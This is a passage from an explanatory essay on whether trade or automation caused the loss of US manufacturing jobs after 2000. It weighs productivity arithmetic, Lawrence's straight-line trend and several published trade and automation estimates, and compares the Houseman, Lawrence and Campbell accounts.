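*Trade vs. Productivity*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the argument with different numbers. Manufacturing's productivity growth relative to the rest of the economy was 25.8 percent in the 1990s and 22.7 percent in the 2000s, yet job losses were ten times greater in the second decade.

These comparisons include the computer industry, which raised manufacturing's productivity growth so much in the 1990s that it hid slow growth elsewhere. In Houseman's figures without computers, the productivity gap rises from 0.4 points a year in 1989–2000 to 2.7 points in 2000–2007. Defenders of the trade explanation can't easily exclude computers to show that output was weak but include them to show that productivity growth was steady.

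### Productivity growth without automation

Houseman's main argument on this point is that labour productivity and automation are different things, so even the 74.5 percent figure is not evidence about automation. She made this argument in the 2018 paper, not in reply to Drum or Grabow.

Contracting out low-paid work raises a factory's measured productivity. Suppose a factory has 80 production workers who each add $100,000 of value and 20 cleaners and packers who each add $40,000. Average value added is $88,000 per worker. If the factory hires an outside company to do the cleaning and packing, the average for its remaining employees rises 14 percent to $100,000, even though everyone works as before. Houseman thinks domestic outsourcing played a fairly small part in the job losses of the 2000s, but sending work abroad has the same effect on the average.

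Furniture provides two real examples of large plants that survived while their most labour-intensive work went elsewhere. Holmes (2011), in *The Case of the Disappearing Large-Employer Manufacturing Plants*, contrasts these Midwestern plants with the collapse of furniture making in the Piedmont region of the Southeast. Good wooden bedroom and dining room furniture takes a lot of skilled handwork. Chinese and other Asian imports surged in the late 1990s, and between 1997 and 2007 most of the large American plants closed and employment in this part of the industry halved. One survivor made furniture that customers assembled themselves, and had mechanised the finishing. The other, Holmes found, imported all of its wooden furniture from China. It still made upholstered furniture, but the cutting and sewing were done in China too.

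Houseman's other example is the car industry. Hicks and Devaraj attribute nearly 600,000 of the industry's lost jobs, or 93 percent, to productivity. But between 2000 and 2007 the industry's real value added rose while the number of vehicles it built fell. Part of that difference comes from adjusting for quality, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics does using carmakers' own estimates of what each improvement cost. Measured output per worker might therefore have risen even if each worker was building fewer vehicles. Simply counting vehicles is also flawed, because it treats a small car and a large pickup as equal. Houseman says Hicks and Devaraj's decomposition can't show how many jobs the industry lost to automation.

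Plant closures affect average productivity most directly. Suppose an industry has two plants with 100 workers each, one making 100 units a year and the other 300. Imports force the first to close. Output falls from 400 units to 300 and employment from 200 to 100, so output per worker rises 50 percent, from 2 units to 3, without any new machines. In logarithms, which make the pieces add up, employment falls by 0.69, output falls by 0.29 and productivity rises by 0.41. Under the identity, productivity therefore accounts for about 58 percent of the job losses, although imports caused all of them. The industry totals would be the same if both plants had stayed open, lost a quarter of their sales and replaced workers with machines until only 100 workers remained between them.

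### How much of the productivity growth came from trade?

These examples show that productivity growth could reflect trade, but not how much of it did. Houseman doesn't estimate how much of the 2.7-point gap trade explains. She and her colleagues did calculate that one part, offshoring bias, added 0.2 to 0.5 points a year to growth in manufacturing's real value added, which would account for at most about a fifth of the gap.

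Plant closures could explain much more of the productivity growth, depending on how unproductive the lost plants were. If all the jobs lost between 2000 and 2007, a fifth of the total, had been in plants half as productive as the average, losing those plants would have raised average output per worker by 12.5 percent, or 1.7 percent a year. If the plants had been three-quarters as productive, the gain would have been only 0.9 percent a year. But closures also reduce output, and manufacturing output excluding computers still grew, so the remaining factories must have been producing considerably more per worker as well. Gordon and Ryu also use closures to explain the growth, and they can't measure the effect either.

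Houseman does cite some evidence on whether technology was responsible, from a study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues of investment in information technology across manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. Outside the computer industry, they found little relationship between that investment and productivity growth, and the relationship faded in the 2000s. Where productivity did grow quickly in industries that used a lot of information technology, output was falling and employment was falling faster. If new equipment had been making goods cheaper, output should have risen. The pattern looks more like an industry shrinking to its least labour-intensive parts under pressure from imports. However, the study covers only information technology, and factories can replace workers with other equipment.

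Houseman also notes that foreign competition may push companies to adopt labour-saving machines, and in such cases she sees no simple way to divide the lost jobs between trade and technology. Teresa Fort, an economist at Dartmouth College, took the same view in Greenberg's *What's the manufacturing job killer, automation or trade?* (2019), a PolitiFact article on the dispute between Houseman and Ball State. Fort added that new technology can also lead companies to trade more.

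## How much of the job loss does trade explain?

Productivity growth reduces factory jobs only if buyers don't buy enough of the extra output. In *Recent Manufacturing Employment Growth* (2017), the Harvard economist Robert Lawrence argues that they haven't, and that productivity growth has therefore shrunk manufacturing's share of employment far more than trade has. He published the paper a month before Houseman's and doesn't mention her.

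### Lawrence's account

Faster productivity growth in manufacturing makes goods cheaper relative to services, but people don't buy enough more of them to keep the same share of workers employed making them. As people get richer, they also spend more of their income on services such as restaurant meals, lawyers and personal trainers. The share of spending that goes to goods therefore falls, and so does the share of workers who make them.

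By Lawrence's figures, the price of goods fell by about three-quarters relative to the price of services and buildings between 1947 and 2016. The quantity of goods Americans bought, relative to services, about doubled. It would have had to quadruple to keep relative spending on goods steady, so that spending halved.

Lawrence's most striking evidence is that a straight line fitted to manufacturing's share of employment from 1960 to 1980 and extended for 30 years almost exactly matches the actual share in 2010. The share fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year both before and after the economy opened up to trade, so someone in 1980 could have predicted the 2010 share without anticipating China's rise.

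Between 1973 and 2010, manufacturing's share of employment fell by 0.40 percentage points a year in the United States and by an average of 0.39 points a year across Lawrence's sample of industrial countries. The sample includes Germany and Japan, which ran trade surpluses in manufactured goods averaging 7.6 and 6.2 percent of GDP. Both kept a higher share of workers in factories than countries without such surpluses, but their shares still fell.

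After 2010 the pattern reversed. Output per full-time factory worker grew by 4.3 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, then fell by a total of 2.2 percent from 2010 to 2016, while manufacturers added 1.6 million jobs. Trade can't explain the job gains, because the deficit in manufactured goods grew from $412 billion to $639 billion. Lawrence attributes the gains to the slowdown in productivity, but this argument is circular in the same way as Grabow's.

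Some economists suspected that the slowdown was a measurement error, but Lawrence uses spending data to argue that it was real. Buyers can notice improvements in quality that the statistics miss, so if goods had kept getting better and cheaper as fast as before, their share of total spending should have kept falling. That share fell from 36.5 percent in 2000 to 32.8 percent in 2008, but was still 32.9 percent in 2016.

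This check is clever because it doesn't rely on a deflator for manufacturing output, but the result is weaker for consumer spending alone. The goods share of consumer spending fell by 2.4 points between 2000 and 2008 and by another 1.6 points by 2016, so the decline slowed by a third rather than stopping. Slower income growth after the recession would also have slowed the shift towards services, regardless of productivity. Still, Atalay and colleagues corrected the deflators directly and also found a real slowdown.

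Houseman's work raises a doubt about the first step of Lawrence's account. She finds that without the computer industry, factory prices have risen nearly as fast as other prices, so there may have been little relative productivity growth for buyers to respond to. Imports from low-wage countries can also make goods cheaper. Houseman notes that real consumption of manufactured goods has grown faster than that of services since 2000, as it would if consumers were responding to cheap imports.

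### What the straight line can show

Campbell (2017) replied to Lawrence in a blog post, *Robert Lawrence's New Manufacturing Paper*. He accepts that faster productivity growth caused the long decline in manufacturing's share of jobs, and says he knows of no economist who disputes it. Houseman, however, disputes the evidence for it. Campbell objects that Lawrence switches between that long decline and the sudden loss of jobs after 2000, which Campbell blames mostly on trade. Houseman also distinguishes the two, though not in reply to Lawrence's 2017 paper.

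Campbell adds that factories' share of a place's jobs can stay on trend while trade ruins the local economy, and gives Detroit as a possible example. Suppose a town has 1,000 jobs, 200 of them in factories. Imports eliminate 50 factory jobs, and then shops and the local government, short of customers and tax revenue, cut another 200. Factories now provide 150 of the town's 750 jobs, which is still 20 percent.

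The distortion must be much smaller nationally, but a trend in the share is imprecise there too. A million factory jobs is well under one percentage point of American employment, so a trend line extended for 30 years would have to be accurate to within that margin to show whether imports from China eliminated a million jobs.

Adams Nager of ITIF objected that a straight-line decline would take manufacturing's share of employment below zero by 2030. Nager argued that if steady productivity gains were shrinking the share, it should fall by a constant percentage each year, so the decline would gradually flatten out. The losses of the 2000s were much steeper than that curve.

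Lawrence answered in a footnote that the straight line fits the data much better than the curve. He also argued that factory employment has historically moved with employment in the rest of the economy, and that this relationship predicts the factory job losses of 2000–2010 almost perfectly.

The first answer arguably supports Nager more than Lawrence. A drop of 0.4 percentage points is 1.3 percent of a 30 percent share but 4 percent of a 10 percent share. For manufacturing's share to keep falling in a straight line, the forces shrinking it had to become about three times as strong in percentage terms. The forecast's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the old forces continued unchanged. CEPR's *Manufacturing employment and the trade deficit* plots percentage changes in the share, which show a sharp decline in the 2000s.

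In his second answer, Lawrence takes weak job growth elsewhere in the economy as given. Nager and Campbell both think the loss of factory jobs helped cause it, because suppliers lost orders and laid-off workers spent less.

AEI, a Washington think tank, goes further than Lawrence and questions whether job losses accelerated at all. It fits a trend to manufacturing's net rate of job creation from 1978 to 2022 and finds the rate negative but flat. A 44-year trend can easily hide a decade of heavy losses, especially if jobs come back afterwards. AEI also finds that plant closures have accounted for a shrinking share of factory job losses since long before Chinese imports surged. This is harder to reconcile with the trade explanation, because both Houseman and Gordon and Ryu use closures to explain why productivity rose.

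The comparison with other countries also changes when it is made by number of jobs. Houseman cites John Benedetto of the US International Trade Commission, who found that between 1998 and 2014 Germany lost almost 9 percent of its factory jobs, far less than the United States, while its working-age population fell by 4.8 percent. Japan lost about the same percentage as the United States, but its working-age population shrank by over 9 percent while America's grew by more than 16 percent. South Korea and China gained factory jobs. Pierce and Schott (2012), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, likewise found that American employment trends differed from those in the European Union, where trade policy towards China had not changed. Campbell notes that most of the factory jobs Germany lost after 1990 were in the former East Germany, which makes Germany a poor guide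 to what happens to factory jobs in a country with a trade surplus.

### Lawrence since 2017

Lawrence has not changed his view. In *Trade surplus or deficit?* (2020), he argued that neither a surplus nor a deficit matters for changes in manufacturing's share of employment. In an interview for EconoFact's *Can Manufacturing Still Provide Inclusive Growth?* (2025), he ranked technology first among the causes of the decline, changing demand second and trade third. He said trade had mattered most in the 1980s, when Japanese steel and cars arrived, and after 2000, with imports from China.

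According to The Irish Times' *Trump’s tariffs won’t deliver many jobs for the US* (2025), Lawrence estimated in June 2025 that manufacturing would gain 2.8 million jobs if tariffs eliminated the deficit in manufactured goods. Of those jobs, 1.3 million would be for production workers. Manufacturing's share of employment would rise by only 1.7 percentage points, to 9.7 percent.

Lawrence considers this a small gain, but 2.8 million is more than half the number of factory jobs that disappeared after 2000. The country already had a large deficit in 2000, so the figure doesn't estimate how many of those jobs trade destroyed. But it shows how the same number can look trivial as a share of employment and large beside the job losses. The Economic Policy Institute's *Robert Lawrence misleads the New York Times on manufacturing* had made a similar complaint years earlier. Lawrence said goods employment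 would fall even without a trade deficit. The institute replied that closing the deficit would create millions of jobs, which could be true even if Lawrence was right.

### What the trade studies measure

Lawrence accepts that imports from China eliminated American factory jobs. He cites an estimate of 985,000 jobs lost from 1999 to 2011, by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2016), and points out that this is less than a fifth of the more than 5 million lost. Campbell complained that the study's figure for manufacturing was really 1.475 million, but the passage Lawrence quotes from the study gives 985,000 in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy.

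A better objection is that the estimate covers only imports from China. Those imports don't explain the remaining four-fifths of the job losses, but that doesn't mean productivity does.

Lawrence's second argument covers trade with every country. He and Edwards calculated how many factory workers it would have taken to make the goods behind the trade deficit, and found that the number fell from 3.3 million in 2000 to 2.7 million in 2010. By this measure, the deficit can't account for any of the decade's job losses. But the number fell because output per worker rose, and part of that rise may have come from trade.

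The estimates of trade's effects each isolate a different cause:

| Cause | Study | Period | Manufacturing jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) | 1990–2007 | a quarter of the decline |
| Chinese imports, including effects on suppliers | Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) | 1999–2011 | 985,000 |
| Rise of the dollar | Campbell (2017) | 1995–2008 | 1.5 million |
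| Multinationals buying parts abroad | Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) | 1993–2011 | 13 percent of the decline |

Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compare commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. A zone full of furniture makers faced much more Chinese competition than one that built aircraft, so the researchers can see whether employment fell further where exposure was greater. This method is good at separating the effect of imports from anything that affected the whole country equally. For the same reason, it misses effects of imports that spread across the whole country, such as weaker demand when laid-off workers spend less.

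Acemoglu and colleagues add the losses that spread through supply chains, such as when a furniture factory closes and stops buying American timber. Campbell considers the estimates of China's effect conservative, because the researchers scaled down their results to reflect how much of the variation their regression explained. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, using a model of the whole economy, estimate a slightly lower figure of 800,000 jobs.

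In a separate paper, Campbell studies the strong dollar of the early 2000s, which made American goods expensive at home and abroad. The study therefore includes lost exports as well as imports from countries other than China. He argues that standard exchange-rate indexes understated the dollar's rise because they didn't allow for the shift in trade towards countries with low prices. He also finds that the jobs didn't return when the dollar fell. Once a company has paid for a factory abroad and learned to run it, it has little reason to abandon it when the exchange rate moves back.

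Boehm and colleagues find large job losses at multinationals, using records of individual plants and a model of how these companies choose between American and foreign parts. Harrison and McMillan (2011) found only a small net loss in the parent companies, because some work abroad supports jobs at home.

The estimates of 985,000 jobs, 1.5 million jobs and 13 percent of about 5 million jobs can't be added together, because they cover different years and overlap. Their sum, roughly 3.1 million jobs or more than half of the losses, would be wrong even if every estimate were right. For example, if a strong dollar led an American carmaker to close a wiring plant in Ohio and buy the wiring from its own factory in China, the same jobs could appear in the figures for the dollar, for Chinese imports and for multinationals.

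The sum would also have two gaps, both of which Houseman mentions. If the carmaker used to export from Ohio and now supplies those customers from China, the lost production doesn't appear in US imports. The estimates also don't capture the full effect of imports on American companies' investment and research, which later studies found had fallen.

Larger estimates usually come from simpler calculations. The Economic Policy Institute attributed 1.9 million lost manufacturing jobs to the growing trade deficit with China between 2001 and 2010. This kind of calculation treats a growing deficit as production that would otherwise have taken place in America. ITIF blames trade and weak competitiveness for more than two-thirds of the 5.7 million manufacturing jobs it counts as lost in the 2000s. To support this, it cites Autor's estimate that 2.4 million jobs were lost to Chinese imports, which it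 calls almost half of the total. But Autor's estimate covers the whole economy, while ITIF's total covers only manufacturing.

Each of the four estimates in the table accounts for less than half of the manufacturing job losses. Houseman bases her judgement that trade was the major factor on the estimates taken together and on the effects they leave out, but nobody has reliably added these up.

### What the automation studies find

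Houseman's conclusion also depends on there being only weak evidence that automation cost factory jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues (2014) found little sign that information technology was replacing factory workers in the 2000s, but they studied only that one kind of equipment.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015) compared trade and automation more directly, using the same regional method for both. Some areas had many workers in routine manual tasks, which are relatively easy to automate. If machines were destroying factory jobs on a large scale, these areas should have lost more of them. Employment in these areas did not fall on net between 1980 and 2007, in manufacturing or outside it, although workers moved between occupations. Areas exposed to Chinese imports did lose jobs, including professional and technical ones. The effects of automation in manufacturing were strongest in the 1980s and much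 weaker by the 2000s.

The timing fits Houseman's argument well. But this method can miss automation just as it can miss imports, because it can't detect machines that every region adopted at the same rate.

Robots are the strongest case for blaming automation. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2017) estimate that robots could substantially reduce employment and wages in future. Houseman replies that American factories had installed too few of them to explain much of the collapse. Carl Frey, an Oxford economist who studies automation, objects that robots matter even after controlling for Chinese imports. That is a fair point against the view that trade was the only cause, but it doesn't answer Houseman's point about numbers, because each robot can eliminate several jobs and there can still be too few robots to account for millions of losses.

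Houseman also cites research on capital's share of income. A wave of automation should have raised that share at workers' expense. It did rise, but the studies attribute the increase to higher markups and to companies moving labour-intensive work abroad.

Teresa Fort, Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2018) found evidence in data on individual firms and plants that both trade and technology contributed to the job losses, but no reliable way to divide the losses between them. The two causes can overlap. When Congress made normal trade relations with China permanent in 2000, it removed the threat of a sudden rise in tariffs on Chinese goods. Pierce and Schott found that industries more affected by the change lost more jobs, partly because American companies responded by investing in labour-saving equipment.

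### The dispute of October 2019

The argument reached a wider audience after Elizabeth Warren blamed trade policy for job losses in a Democratic presidential debate in October 2019. An Associated Press fact check attributed the losses to automation instead, and Paul Krugman and others objected. The fact-checkers had little basis in the research for treating the matter as settled, though the research didn't prove Warren right either.

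Houseman put her case to a general audience the same month, in the EconTalk interview *Susan Houseman on Manufacturing* (2019). According to the programme's summary, she argued that trade was the main cause of the job losses and that productivity played a small role. The claim about productivity goes further than her paper, in which productivity accounts for three-quarters of the gap in employment growth in 2000–2007 even without computers.

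Autor endorsed Houseman's argument in 2018. He knows the evidence on trade and automation unusually well because he worked on the regional studies of both, but he is hardly a neutral judge of research that relies heavily on his own. He, Dorn and Hanson estimated that Chinese imports caused a quarter of the decline in factory jobs, so his endorsement doesn't establish that trade caused most of it.
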